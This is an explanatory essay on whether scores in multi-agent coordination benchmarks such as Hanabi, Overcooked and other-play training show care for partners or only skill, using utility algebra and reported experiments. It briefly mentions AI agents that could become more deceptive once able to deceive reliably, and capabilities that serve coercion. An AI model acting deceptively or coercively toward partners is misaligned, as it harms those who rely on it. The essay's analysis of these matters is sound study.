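# Do tests of coordination with unfamiliar partners measure skill or care?

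## What the benchmarks measure and what care would mean

Researchers studying coordination with unfamiliar partners try to build AI agents (programs that choose actions) that work well with people or other programs they have never met. They usually score these agents in games. In one such game, a simulated kitchen, an agent might hand a plate to a stranger. The stranger then serves a meal on it, and both players receive the same points.

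Passing the plate helped the stranger, but it is less clear what this shows about the agent, because agents of very different kinds would have done the same. One agent might pass the plate because it also earns the points for the meal. Another might have picked up a habit, through long training, of passing plates to whoever stands at the counter. A third might give some weight to how the stranger fares, and would pass the plate even if only the stranger gained by it. Since all three would get the same score, the question is whether a good score with strangers gives any reason to think that an agent cares how they fare.

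### Rewards, games and conventions

Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A reward function gives the expected reward for taking a given action in a given state of the environment. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The reward is therefore a designer's score for behaviour. These definitions leave open whether a trained agent wants anything, and whether it wants reward in particular.

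When several agents act together, much depends on how their rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward from every outcome. In a purely competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when two cooks need the same stove but each earns points only for their own dishes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) counts the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, each the basis of a well-known benchmark, among the games of pure common interest.

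A common-payoff test gives every agent the same reward, so their objectives are identical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives, not identical ones. Their objectives are identical only if they win or lose the prize as a team. People's objectives are rarely identical, even when they cooperate. Two players on the same side may both want to win the match, but each may also want to score the winning point. A common-payoff test therefore removes by design a conflict of interest that is present, to some degree, in most dealings between people.

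Agents with the same objectives can still fail together if they follow different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if both sides follow it, such as driving on the left. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned one copy on US driving rules, under which drivers move right to make way for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. Together the two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models are long out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Neither copy stood to gain by blocking the road, so the failure was not a sign of ill will. Successful coordination is not, by itself, a sign of good will either.

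Private conventions like these develop easily in self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Two programs that learn together can come to use any signal without lowering their score. Cross-play removes this advantage by pairing the agent with partners from independent training runs. The difference in score can be very large. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports Hanabi agents that scored close to the maximum with their training partners and almost nothing with one another.

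### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research traditions study meetings between strangers, and they differ in who the stranger is and what the agent may learn about it.

Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the problem of coordinating agents trained by separate designers who had no way to agree on a strategy. Their example is autonomous cars from several firms sharing a road. The agents meet once, with their policies already fixed. A policy takes the history of play as an input, so an agent can respond to what its partner does during the game, but it has no time to revise the policy and knows nothing about this partner from earlier games. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner's designers prepared it to meet strangers.

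Ad hoc teamwork drops that assumption. The teammates may be arbitrary, and the agent usually builds a model of them as it plays. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes a common method, in which the agent starts with a list of player types, updates the probability of each as it watches its teammate act, and chooses the action with the best expected result. The agent cannot arrange roles in advance or rewrite its teammates' policies, so it has to adapt its own actions to theirs.

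Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. In the general case, teammates may also have objectives of their own. In a football team of strangers, a forward's contract may reward goals and a midfielder's may reward assists. Teammates' interests can therefore diverge somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much, because the survey is inconsistent about the limit. In one place they require that individual objectives do not conflict with the common task, and in another only that they are not purely adversarial to it. On the stricter reading, no player ever has to choose between the team's success and a private bonus, so a test built on it would never require an agent to give anything up for a teammate.

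Du and colleagues define the field even more broadly. They include work in which agents meet strangers who may not share their overall goal, and must reciprocate the cooperation of like-minded partners while resisting those who would exploit them. "Success with unfamiliar partners" therefore covers tests with quite different reward structures. The claim that such success provides little evidence about care is most plausible for common-payoff tests and does not automatically apply to mixed-motive ones.

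### Skill, care and three meanings of cooperation

Coordination skill is the ability to choose actions that fit a partner's actions so that a joint task succeeds. Care, or other-regarding motivation, means giving weight to another's good for its own sake, and not only as a means to one's own ends. A simple formula expresses how much weight an agent gives:

u = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

Here u is the agent's utility, which its choices tend to maximise, and w is its care weight. An agent is selfish if w is zero, caring if w is positive, and spiteful if w is negative. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by passing the plate and its partner gains 3. Passing changes u by 3w − 1, so an agent with a w of 0.5 passes the plate and an agent with a w of 0.2 keeps it. In the original kitchen, both players receive the same points for the meal, so both of these agents pass the plate, and so does an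 agent with a w of zero.

The formula needs some caution even where payoffs differ. An agent that gives up a point today because it expects a favour tomorrow will appear to have a positive w if only today's round is observed. This is instrumental helping, in which an agent helps because it serves its own ends, through a shared reward, a returned favour or a reputation. Estimates of w from behaviour are therefore reliable only to the extent that the experimenter can rule out such returns.

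People use the word "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits another, the ability to produce that behaviour, and the motive behind it. Each can occur without the others. A cook may care a great deal about a colleague but be too clumsy to help. A plate dispenser benefits whoever takes a plate, but has neither skill nor motive. A confidence trickster reads other people well and coordinates smoothly with them, but means them harm. A benchmark score records joint results. If a tester pairs the agent with many strangers, the scores can be fairly good evidence of ability, but inferring motive from ability requires a separate argument.

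An agent with a w of zero can still model its partner's wishes accurately and act on that model to the partner's benefit. Skilled coordination often requires this attention to what the partner wants, which makes it easy to mistake for care. Dafoe and colleagues give an example in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while Column prefers C whatever Row does. If Row does not know Column's preference, Row may choose D, and both lose by it. If Row does know, Row predicts that Column will choose C and joins in, and both reach their best outcome. Row's own payoffs are sufficient to explain this choice. Row used Column's preferences to predict what Column would do, and did not need to value Column's satisfaction.

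### Capabilities and dispositions

Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their research agenda, which they organise around cooperative capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and rules. They describe these as mostly cognitive skills. They take agents' fundamental preferences as given and largely leave giving machines the right preferences to a neighbouring field, AI alignment. Researchers who take this approach can study how agents with given preferences find joint gains without measuring w.

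The same agenda gives a strong reason to separate capability from motive. Many capabilities that help agents cooperate also help them coerce, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from another through threats or force. Understanding a partner reveals the partner's weaknesses. Skill in sending messages that others believe are honest is useful to a liar. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can build environments that test the "coercive disposition" of AI agents, which would be a different kind of test from one that scores skill.

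Hammond and colleagues consider cooperative dispositions as well as cooperative capabilities. They compare dispositions to character traits, which can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal but still affect how the agent pursues it. They warn against treating AI systems too much like people and accept that dispositions and capabilities are not always independent, since an agent may become more deceptive only after it has acquired the ability to deceive reliably.

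Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes put populations of three language models into a repeated social dilemma, a game where selfish choices damage the common good. Later generations could inherit strategies that had done well. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated steadily, around 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 began at around 70 percent and declined, and Google's Gemini was often below 60 percent. Because the models started with similar capabilities, Hammond and colleagues suggest that dispositions can also play a critical part in such outcomes. The experiment is reasonable evidence that models with roughly equal capabilities can differ in their tendency to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence about care, because in a repeated game a model can benefit later from being generous.

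A cooperative disposition need not involve care. Hammond and colleagues list inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes) and greater concern for future rewards among the dispositions that have improved cooperation in simulated dilemmas. A patient fisher whose w is zero may still spare the stock to protect their own later catches.

Later work draws finer distinctions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Its 28 propensities include altruism, defined as valuing other players' gains, and, separately, cooperativeness, a tendency to prefer joint outcomes. The battery is so far a classification with test items. Its validation compared two sets of machine-generated labels for those items and did not estimate any AI system's propensities.

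Even a well-measured tendency to help would not reveal why the agent helps. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) separate how far agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as a communication channel or a good model of one another. Among agents that want to cooperate, they distinguish those that value another's success as an end from those that support another only because their goals coincide. The two kinds may behave alike until an agent's interests diverge from its partner's. Perrault and Wilder argue that an agent that values its group's success as an end should keep cooperating with a copy of itself even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while an agent that cooperates because copies share its goals should stop.

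Perrault and Wilder also give an example from outside games. In a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. Perrault and Wilder ask whether this shows that the agents valued helping one another, and judge that the public evidence would hardly settle the question. The motive is even less certain when an agent passes a plate for shared points.

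### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim about benchmarks is that success with unfamiliar partners is no evidence of care, and the weak form is that it is poor evidence.

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Under the strong form of the claim, caring and selfish agents are equally likely to succeed with strangers, so a success should not change an observer's opinion about whether an agent cares. Under the weak form, the two probabilities may differ, but only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of caring agents and 80 percent of selfish agents pass a test. If an observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be caring or selfish, seeing it pass should raise their estimate of the probability that it cares from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

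The strong form is much easier to refute. It would be false if some common training method tended to produce skill and care together, or if a test thought to have a common payoff contained a hidden conflict of interest that selfish agents handled badly. The weak form could still be true in either case, as long as selfish agents with enough skill continued to pass at nearly the same rate. The evidence therefore has to be weighed against both forms. It includes formal results about shared rewards, benchmark scores, games with diverging interests, experiments on language-model agents, and studies of children and chimpanzees.

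## Why a shared reward hides the motive

When both players receive the same points, an agent's care weight has no effect on how it ranks its options. The derivation takes one step. If each player receives r, the agent's own payoff and its partner's payoff are both r, and the formula for utility becomes

u = r + w × r = (1 + w)r

The factor 1 + w is the same for every plan and is positive when w is above −1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the order of the utilities. The plan that earns the most points is therefore the best plan for a selfish agent, a caring agent and a mildly spiteful one.

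Suppose two cooks can follow one of three plans, which give each of them 100, 60 or 0 points. The agent's utility then depends on its care weight as follows.

| Points to each player | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = −0.5 | w = −1 | w = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a w of 0, 1 or −0.5, the agent chooses the plan that earns 100 points. With a w of −1 it is indifferent, because it values only its lead over its partner and no plan gives either player a lead. With a w of −1.5 it prefers the plan that earns nothing, because its partner losing a point matters more to it than losing one itself. A high score is therefore some evidence against extreme spite.

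The result also holds for long games with uncertain outcomes. In the games that Hu and colleagues study, the goal is to maximize the expected sum of the shared rewards. Adding care multiplies that sum by 1 + w, so two agents with different care weights but the same beliefs about their partner will rank all policies the same way.

The derivation assumes that each player has only points at stake. If one cook finds walking to the counter tiring, or a human partner would rather chop than wash up, their real payoffs differ even though their scores match, and w can matter again. The derivation also assumes that w stays fixed. An agent whose w rose during the game would count later points more heavily than earlier ones, which could change its choice between a quick meal and a slow one.

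### When a choice can reveal the care weight

If choosing one option over another changes an agent's payoff by x and its partner's by y, the agent prefers that option when x + wy is above zero, where w is the weight it gives its partner's payoff (zero for a selfish agent, positive for a caring one). When x and y are both positive, x + wy is above zero for both kinds of agent, so they choose alike. To tell them apart, a tester needs a choice in which one option gives the agent a higher payoff and the other gives its partner a higher payoff.

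For instance, an agent might choose between 10 points for itself with 2 for its partner, and 7 for itself with 8 for its partner. The second division gives the agent 3 fewer points and its partner 6 more, so the agent chooses it only if w is above 0.5. The choice shows whether w is above or below 0.5, and a tester can narrow the range by varying how many points the agent gives up to help. A tester can also offer choices that don't affect the agent's own payoff. If the agent gets 5 points either way and its partner gets 0 or 10, the agent will prefer the 10 if w is positive and be indifferent if w is zero.

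Some games that look like pure tests of coordination meet this condition. Dafoe and colleagues give a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare always gets 0. Both prefer the joint hunt, but a hunter who chooses hare may leave the other with a loss. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt the stag with probability p, hunting the stag has the higher utility when 2.2p(1 + w) is above 1.2. A selfish agent therefore hunts the stag only if p is above about 0.55, while an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own (w = 1) does so if p is above about 0.27.

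When p is 0.4, then, the caring agent hunts the stag and the selfish one does not. They act differently because a mismatch gives the two players unequal payoffs, which cannot happen in a common-payoff game. Even here, hunting the stag is weak evidence of care, since a selfish agent that trusted its partner more, with a p of 0.6, would also hunt it.

Options that rank differently are necessary for identifying w, but they are not sufficient, because an agent may help in the hope of a return. Perrault and Wilder imagine language models that give up fictional credits so that other models receive more, and argue that this alone would not establish concern for the others. They propose several comparisons:

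- The tester varies whether the partner will learn of the choice. If helping changes, expected returns explain part of it.
- The tester replaces credits with something the partner can enjoy but hardly use, such as a task it prefers. Helping in a single meeting is then stronger evidence of concern.
- The tester changes the description of the partner without changing how useful the partner is. If helping changes, concern probably plays a part, but no change would settle nothing.
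- The tester makes the partner more or less useful. If helping stays the same, that counts against an instrumental explanation, but a change could have either cause.

Each comparison depends on the tester having changed only the intended factor, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several. These comparisons reveal little about an agent's motive in a common-payoff game, because whatever helps the partner helps the agent by the same amount.

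### The same condition in psychology

Social psychologists arrived at a similar condition by studying people. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out interdependence theory in books of 1959 and 1978. The theory describes a social situation by how each person's actions affect their own and the other's outcomes. On this view, a situation reveals a disposition only if the disposition can affect how someone behaves in it, so a situation in which people have nothing to give away can't show whether they are generous or mean.

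Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, built a framework on this idea and tested it against 770 studies of economic games. They call the openings that a situation provides "affordances". A chance to exploit someone, for example, is an affordance for expressing unconditional concern for others. One of the 51 traits they examined, social value orientation, is closely related to w. It is the weight that people give to their own and others' outcomes.

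Its correlation with prosocial behaviour depended strongly on the game. The correlation was 0.32 in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. It was 0.40 for the trustee in the Trust Game, who receives money from another player and decides how much to return, although that figure comes from only six samples. It was −0.03 for the responder in the Ultimatum Game, who accepts or refuses a proposed split, knowing that a refusal leaves both players with nothing. If the offer is 20 out of 100, accepting has a utility of 20 + 80w, where w is the weight the responder gives to the other player's payoff. That is positive for every w above −0.25, so selfish and caring responders should both accept.

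This fits the identification condition well, with two reservations. First, psychologists usually measure social value orientation by asking people to divide hypothetical sums, which is much like playing the Dictator Game, and Thielmann and colleagues accept that this resemblance probably inflates the correlations. The resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty-humility, a questionnaire trait that includes being fair to people one could exploit, shows a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.26 for dictators, 0.22 for trustees and 0.02 for responders. Second, the near-zero result for responders could have another cause. Caring people may dislike unequal splits more than selfish people do, and their tendency to refuse such splits could cancel out a tendency to accept them for the proposer's sake.

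The degree of conflict between individual and group interests also mattered. In games where people cooperate by giving up some of their own payoff to benefit the group, traits such as social value orientation predicted cooperation better when the conflict was high, while Machiavellianism and competitiveness predicted uncooperative behaviour better when it was low. Under the utility formula, this may be because people need a higher w to help when they have to give up more. The choice to help therefore separates the very caring from the mildly caring when the sacrifice is large, and the indifferent and the spiteful from everyone else when it is small. With identical payoffs, the w needed to help falls to −1, and few people are likely to be below that.

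That last step is an extrapolation, since Thielmann and colleagues left out coordination games in which the players' interests largely correspond. *Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet, 2019) also provides evidence against the framework itself. Across a series of games with real payments and two large studies of people's daily experiences, it found only inconsistent support for a link between honesty-humility and prosocial behaviour. The link did not depend on how much conflict or power the situation contained, or on how much people perceived. The effect of people's traits may therefore depend less on the structure of a situation than the framework implies. This does not affect the algebra, which concerns what a choice could reveal, not how reliably people's choices reveal it.

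### Success as evidence of care

Success is evidence of care only if caring agents succeed more often, and the comparison should be between agents of equal skill. Suppose that 60 of 100 caring agents and 40 of 100 uncaring agents are skilled, and that skilled agents always succeed with strangers and unskilled agents never do. Of the 100 agents that succeed, 60 care, so a success raises the probability of care from 50 to 60 percent, even though caring agents succeed no more often than uncaring agents of equal skill.

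That increase comes entirely from the assumed link between skill and care. If 40 of the caring agents and 60 of the uncaring ones had been skilled, the same success would have lowered the probability that the agent cares to 40 percent. The score does not show which of these populations an agent comes from, so evidence for the link has to come from elsewhere. Likewise, a developer who trains many agents and keeps the highest scorers selects for skill, and for care only if the two are already correlated.

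Care might still improve scores slightly by increasing effort. In the example with three plans, the best plan beats the next by 40 units of utility for a selfish agent (w = 0) and by 80 for a caring one (w = 1). Real agents may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a standard model of such errors, if the selfish agent picks the better of these two plans 73 percent of the time, the caring agent picks it 88 percent of the time. An observer who initially thought an agent was 50 percent likely to be caring would move to about 55 percent after seeing one correct choice. This would refute the strong form of the claim, that success is no evidence of care. It is only a minor objection to the weak form, because a selfish agent that valued points twice as much would match the caring agent exactly.

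### Is maximising the team's reward already care?

A designer of such agents might reply that there is no real distinction. The agent pursues the team's reward as an end, and within the game the partner's good consists of that same reward, so the word "care" seems to add nothing.

In a common-payoff game, the team's reward, the agent's own reward and its partner's reward are the same number. They differ only when the players can receive different payoffs. Suppose an agent can choose among three options: 10 points for itself and 0 for its partner, 7 for each, or 2 for itself and 9 for its partner. An agent that maximises its own reward chooses the first, one that maximises the total chooses the second, and one that maximises its partner's reward chooses the third. All three agents would have earned the same score in the original kitchen.

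The objection is right about one case. If an agent and its partner will only ever interact where their payoffs are identical, the partner loses nothing from the agent's lack of care. A designer may also write the partner's separate payoff into the agent's objective. That design would be a reason to credit the agent with a positive w, but the score would add no further evidence.

Common interest can result from care. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a machine with the preferences its user intends has a pure common interest with that user. In a benchmark, the common interest comes instead from the scoring rule, which gives every agent the same points as its partner whatever the agent prefers. A tester therefore cannot infer from this common interest that the agent cares.

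Perrault and Wilder add that the boundary between an AI agent and others is unclear. Developers can copy an agent or branch it into several versions, and the agent may not sharply distinguish "self" from "other". If an agent counted the whole team as itself, maximising the team's reward would be self-interest on a larger scale. The formula for u could not describe that agent until someone decided whose payoff was the agent's own.

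### Team reasoning and the "we" perspective

The theory of team reasoning gives a more developed account of acting as a group. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, the psychologist Andrew Colman and the philosopher Natalie Gold have defended versions of it. They often illustrate it with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without communicating. In one version, each player gets 10 if both choose High, 5 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

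Although High seems obviously right, a player who asks "What is best for me, given what the other will do?" gets no definite answer, because High is the best reply to High and Low is the best reply to Low. A team reasoner instead asks "What should we do?", sees that the best outcome comes from both choosing High, and so chooses High. If coordinating with strangers requires team reasoning, success might seem to be evidence of something close to care.

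Care does not solve the puzzle, however. With w = 1, the payoffs of 10 and 5 become utilities of 20 and 10, but Low is still the best reply to Low. Defenders of team reasoning use this point to argue that the players need a different way of reasoning, because kinder preferences would not help. A selfish player can also take the team's point of view. A footballer who plays only for the wage can still ask what the team should do and then do his part.

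It is also unclear whether success requires team reasoning. A player who thinks the other will choose High with a probability above one third can expect to do better by choosing High. An agent trained with varied partners could learn this by trial and error. Hu and colleagues take a collective point of view when they ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on. But they also prove that, under their assumptions, a designer cannot gain by switching from their proposed rule if the other designer follows it. A designer who cares only about the shared reward therefore has no reason to break the agreement.

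Team reasoning would be more relevant to care if agents kept using it when their interests diverged. An agent that still asked what "we" should do, and judged the answer by total payoff, would give up 1 point so that its partner gained 3, as would an agent with a w of 1. If agents that coordinate well with strangers usually reason this way, their success is evidence that they would make sacrifices for a teammate. Researchers can find out whether they do only by observing them in games where the players' payoffs differ.

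### Agents that may have no motives

It may be a mistake to call a trained agent either selfish or caring, because a program could follow an excellent policy without representing anyone's payoff, including its own.

This objection is sound against anyone who concludes that high scorers must be selfish because their scores do not prove that they care. But it adds another kind of agent that can succeed without caring, so we still cannot infer care from success. The care weight can still usefully summarise behaviour. If an agent chooses as though its w were 0.5 across many different trade-offs, its partners can predict what it will do for them, whatever produces the choices. In a common-payoff game, the weight cannot serve even this purpose, because every w above −1 fits the behaviour equally well.

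Care in the full sense requires more than a pattern of choices. An agent that learned to pass plates in a kitchen with shared rewards might keep passing them after a tester changed the rules so that only the partner earned points. Its choices would suggest a positive w, even though it was acting only out of habit.

Language models raise a practical version of the same problem. Perrault and Wilder note that the preferences of such models are unclear, and that an experimenter cannot pay them as one pays human volunteers. Researchers can ask a model to pursue rewards in a fictional scenario, or train it to prefer an invented currency, but nobody has established which method gives more reliable results. Perrault and Wilder also warn that reframing a task can dramatically change how current models behave. A w estimated in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

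### Failure does not show indifference

If caring and uncaring agents of equal skill succeed equally often, an agent's failure with a stranger is not evidence that it is indifferent to its partner. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers and score only if they choose the same one. They match one time in ten, however much each wants the other to do well. Similarly, if two friends lose each other in New York, knowing the city may help them guess where to meet, but affection alone is not enough to work out which landmark to choose.

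When partners' payoffs differ, strong care can even cause a failure. Suppose two friends cannot communicate, and one prefers the opera while the other prefers football. Each gets 2 if both go to his or her own favourite, 1 if both go to the other's favourite, and nothing if they end up apart. If both are selfish, each may go to their own favourite, and they miss each other. If both have a w above 1, each ranks the other's favourite higher and may go there, so they miss each other again. Someone who knew only that they had failed to meet could not tell whether they were selfish or devoted.

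## Hanabi and other-play: coordinating without arbitrary conventions

Caring about each other does not help two strangers pull the same lever, so researchers who want agents to succeed with strangers have worked on how agents choose and interpret signals. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two to five players share one score.

### The rules, and why players need conventions

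The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum score is 25. The game is hard because players can see everyone's cards except their own.

A player can do one of three things on a turn:

- Give a hint, by naming a colour or a rank and pointing to every matching card in another player's hand. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
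- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. If it is the next card in its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the group loses one of its three lives, and under the published rules a group that loses all three scores zero.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). They calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints: eight from the initial tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. If someone points to a single red card in your hand, you may infer that you can play it now, because otherwise they would have had little reason to mention it.

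Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the red stack is empty and the white 2 is the only 2 that can be played. Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2, but not that it is red. Carl will probably assume it is the white 2 and play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, sees that this would be a mistake. The only sensible reason for Ann's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, so he plays it, and Carl's red 2 then fits. Ann has used one token to get two cards onto the stacks.

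Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players gain from reading hints in this way. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In 9,017 plays on the website hanab.live, people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The difference is probably smaller for casual players, because the site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. It also doesn't isolate the effect of conventions, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would produce a difference too.

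Some conventions are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player who hints "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". A stranger has no way to work out such a code.

### The challenge of joining a new team

Bard and colleagues proposed a self-play challenge and a challenge for ad hoc teams. In the ad hoc challenge, the tested agent joins teammates from a pool it has never met. It first sees ten games that the teammates played among themselves. It then takes one player's place for a single game, after which the testers reset its memory. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each team, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. The samples give the agent a chance to learn what its teammates' signals mean before it has to use them.

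The agents available at the time could not use the samples, so the first results show only how well separately learned conventions happened to fit together. Bard and colleagues took ten agents from independent training runs, added one trained by a different method, and had each pair play 1,000 games. In two-player games, every agent scored about 20 or more when paired with itself. Scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of them. The training runs had produced incompatible conventions. One agent used colour hints to show that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play. Bard and colleagues also tried to include SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, but it kept crashing because the learned agents made moves its rules did not allow for.

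Language models can fail for the same reason. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), GPT 5.2 misread a hint from Gemini 3 Pro because the two models assumed different conventions.

### Other-play, step by step

Hu and colleagues developed a training method called other-play to avoid such private codes. They explain it with a variant of the lever game. When ten identical levers each give both players a reward of 1 for a match, a player paired with a stranger can expect only 0.1. In the variant, one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. If both players choose among the levers that give 1, they match one time in nine, so each expects about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so both players can single it out without prior agreement and each receive 0.9.

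Agents trained by self-play do not find this solution. Two training partners settle on one of the levers that give a reward of 1 and do perfectly well together, but agents from another training run will probably have settled on a different one.

Other-play begins with the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the states, observations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged. Call one such relabelling φ and the set of all of them Φ. To belong to Φ, a relabelling must preserve the probability of every change of state and every observation. It must also preserve the reward:

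R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the current state, a is what the players do, and s′ is the next state. In the lever game, Φ contains every way of shuffling the nine levers that give a reward of 1, while the 0.9 lever stays in place. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. They could not rearrange the ranks, because each stack has to run from 1 to 5.

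The next step is to change what training maximises. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected sum of shared rewards when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. The two methods then have these objectives:

- Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)
- Other-play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every φ in Φ

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels shuffled. Suppose both policies choose the third lever, which pays 1. The value is 1 under self-play but only 0.11 under other-play, because the shuffled partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine levers that pay 1. If both choose the 0.9 lever, shuffling makes no difference and the value is 0.9, so other-play selects that lever.

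At the start of every training game, the program randomly relabels the card colours separately for each agent, so a card that looks blue to one agent may look red to its partner. The code "blue means play your leftmost card" then stops working, because the hint may reach the partner as "red". Codes based on rank still work, because the ranks are not relabelled. A developer can add this step to almost any existing training algorithm.

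Hu and colleagues argue that designers who cannot share labels should all adopt other-play. Without shared labels, a learning method is as likely to produce one relabelled version of a policy as any other, so a designer is in effect choosing a random mixture of all the versions. Other-play finds the mixture with the highest expected reward. Hu and colleagues conclude that no designer gains by being the only one to abandon it, and that no other stable arrangement has a higher expected reward.

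### What the objective leaves unchanged

Both objectives use the same function J. Other-play changes only the partner's policy, and the condition on R ensures that relabelling does not change anyone's reward. Training this way prepares an agent for a wider range of partners, but the agent still maximises the same shared points.

Adding care to the objective would not change the result. Because the players share a reward, a care weight of w multiplies the value of every policy by 1 + w. Averaging over relabelled partners does not change this, so the same policies are best for any w above −1. A developer who wanted a selfish agent and one who wanted a caring agent could run the same training and keep the same program.

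A purely selfish agent would also pull the 0.9 lever when it meets a stranger, because its own expected reward is 0.9 with that lever and 0.11 with any other. So the choice doesn't show that an agent is accepting less for its partner's sake.

### Early scores with programs and people

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on top of an existing Hanabi algorithm, the Simplified Action Decoder. They also tried adding an auxiliary task, in which the agent learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable. They trained 12 agents per version, using four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The average scores were as follows.

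| Training method | With training partner | With independently trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents with almost identical scores in self-play could differ by nearly 20 points with unfamiliar partners. Other-play accounts for only part of the improvement, since the auxiliary task alone raised the score slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards, which independently trained agents are more likely to have in common.

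Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15. Across the 20 decks, the other-play agent did better on 15, tied on two and did worse on three. Players lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. They kept their points in those games, so both averages would have been lower under the published rules. Hu and colleagues called the results preliminary.

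The same experiments exposed a weakness in other-play. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Because the hint meant the same thing whatever the colour, shuffling the colours does not break this convention, but a stranger still has no reason to expect it.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addressed this weakness by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. If a partner says a card is green, the agent knows it is green. To infer that the card is also playable, the agent must assume something about how the partner chooses hints, and off-belief learning controls that assumption.

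At each step, the agent chooses the action that would be best if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced all the past actions and the policy it is learning, π₁, were to produce all the future ones. In the basic version, π₀ chooses at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so the agent has no use for hidden codes. During training, a separate model generates hands that the agent could be holding if past actions had been random, and the agent learns from simulated play with those hands.

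In one example game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game with 1 point for the pair. Bob can decline to guess, which earns them half a point. Agents trained by self-play used the light, but different training runs gave it opposite meanings, so when agents from different runs were paired, they scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as uninformative, so Alice does best to remove the barrier, and every pair scores 5.

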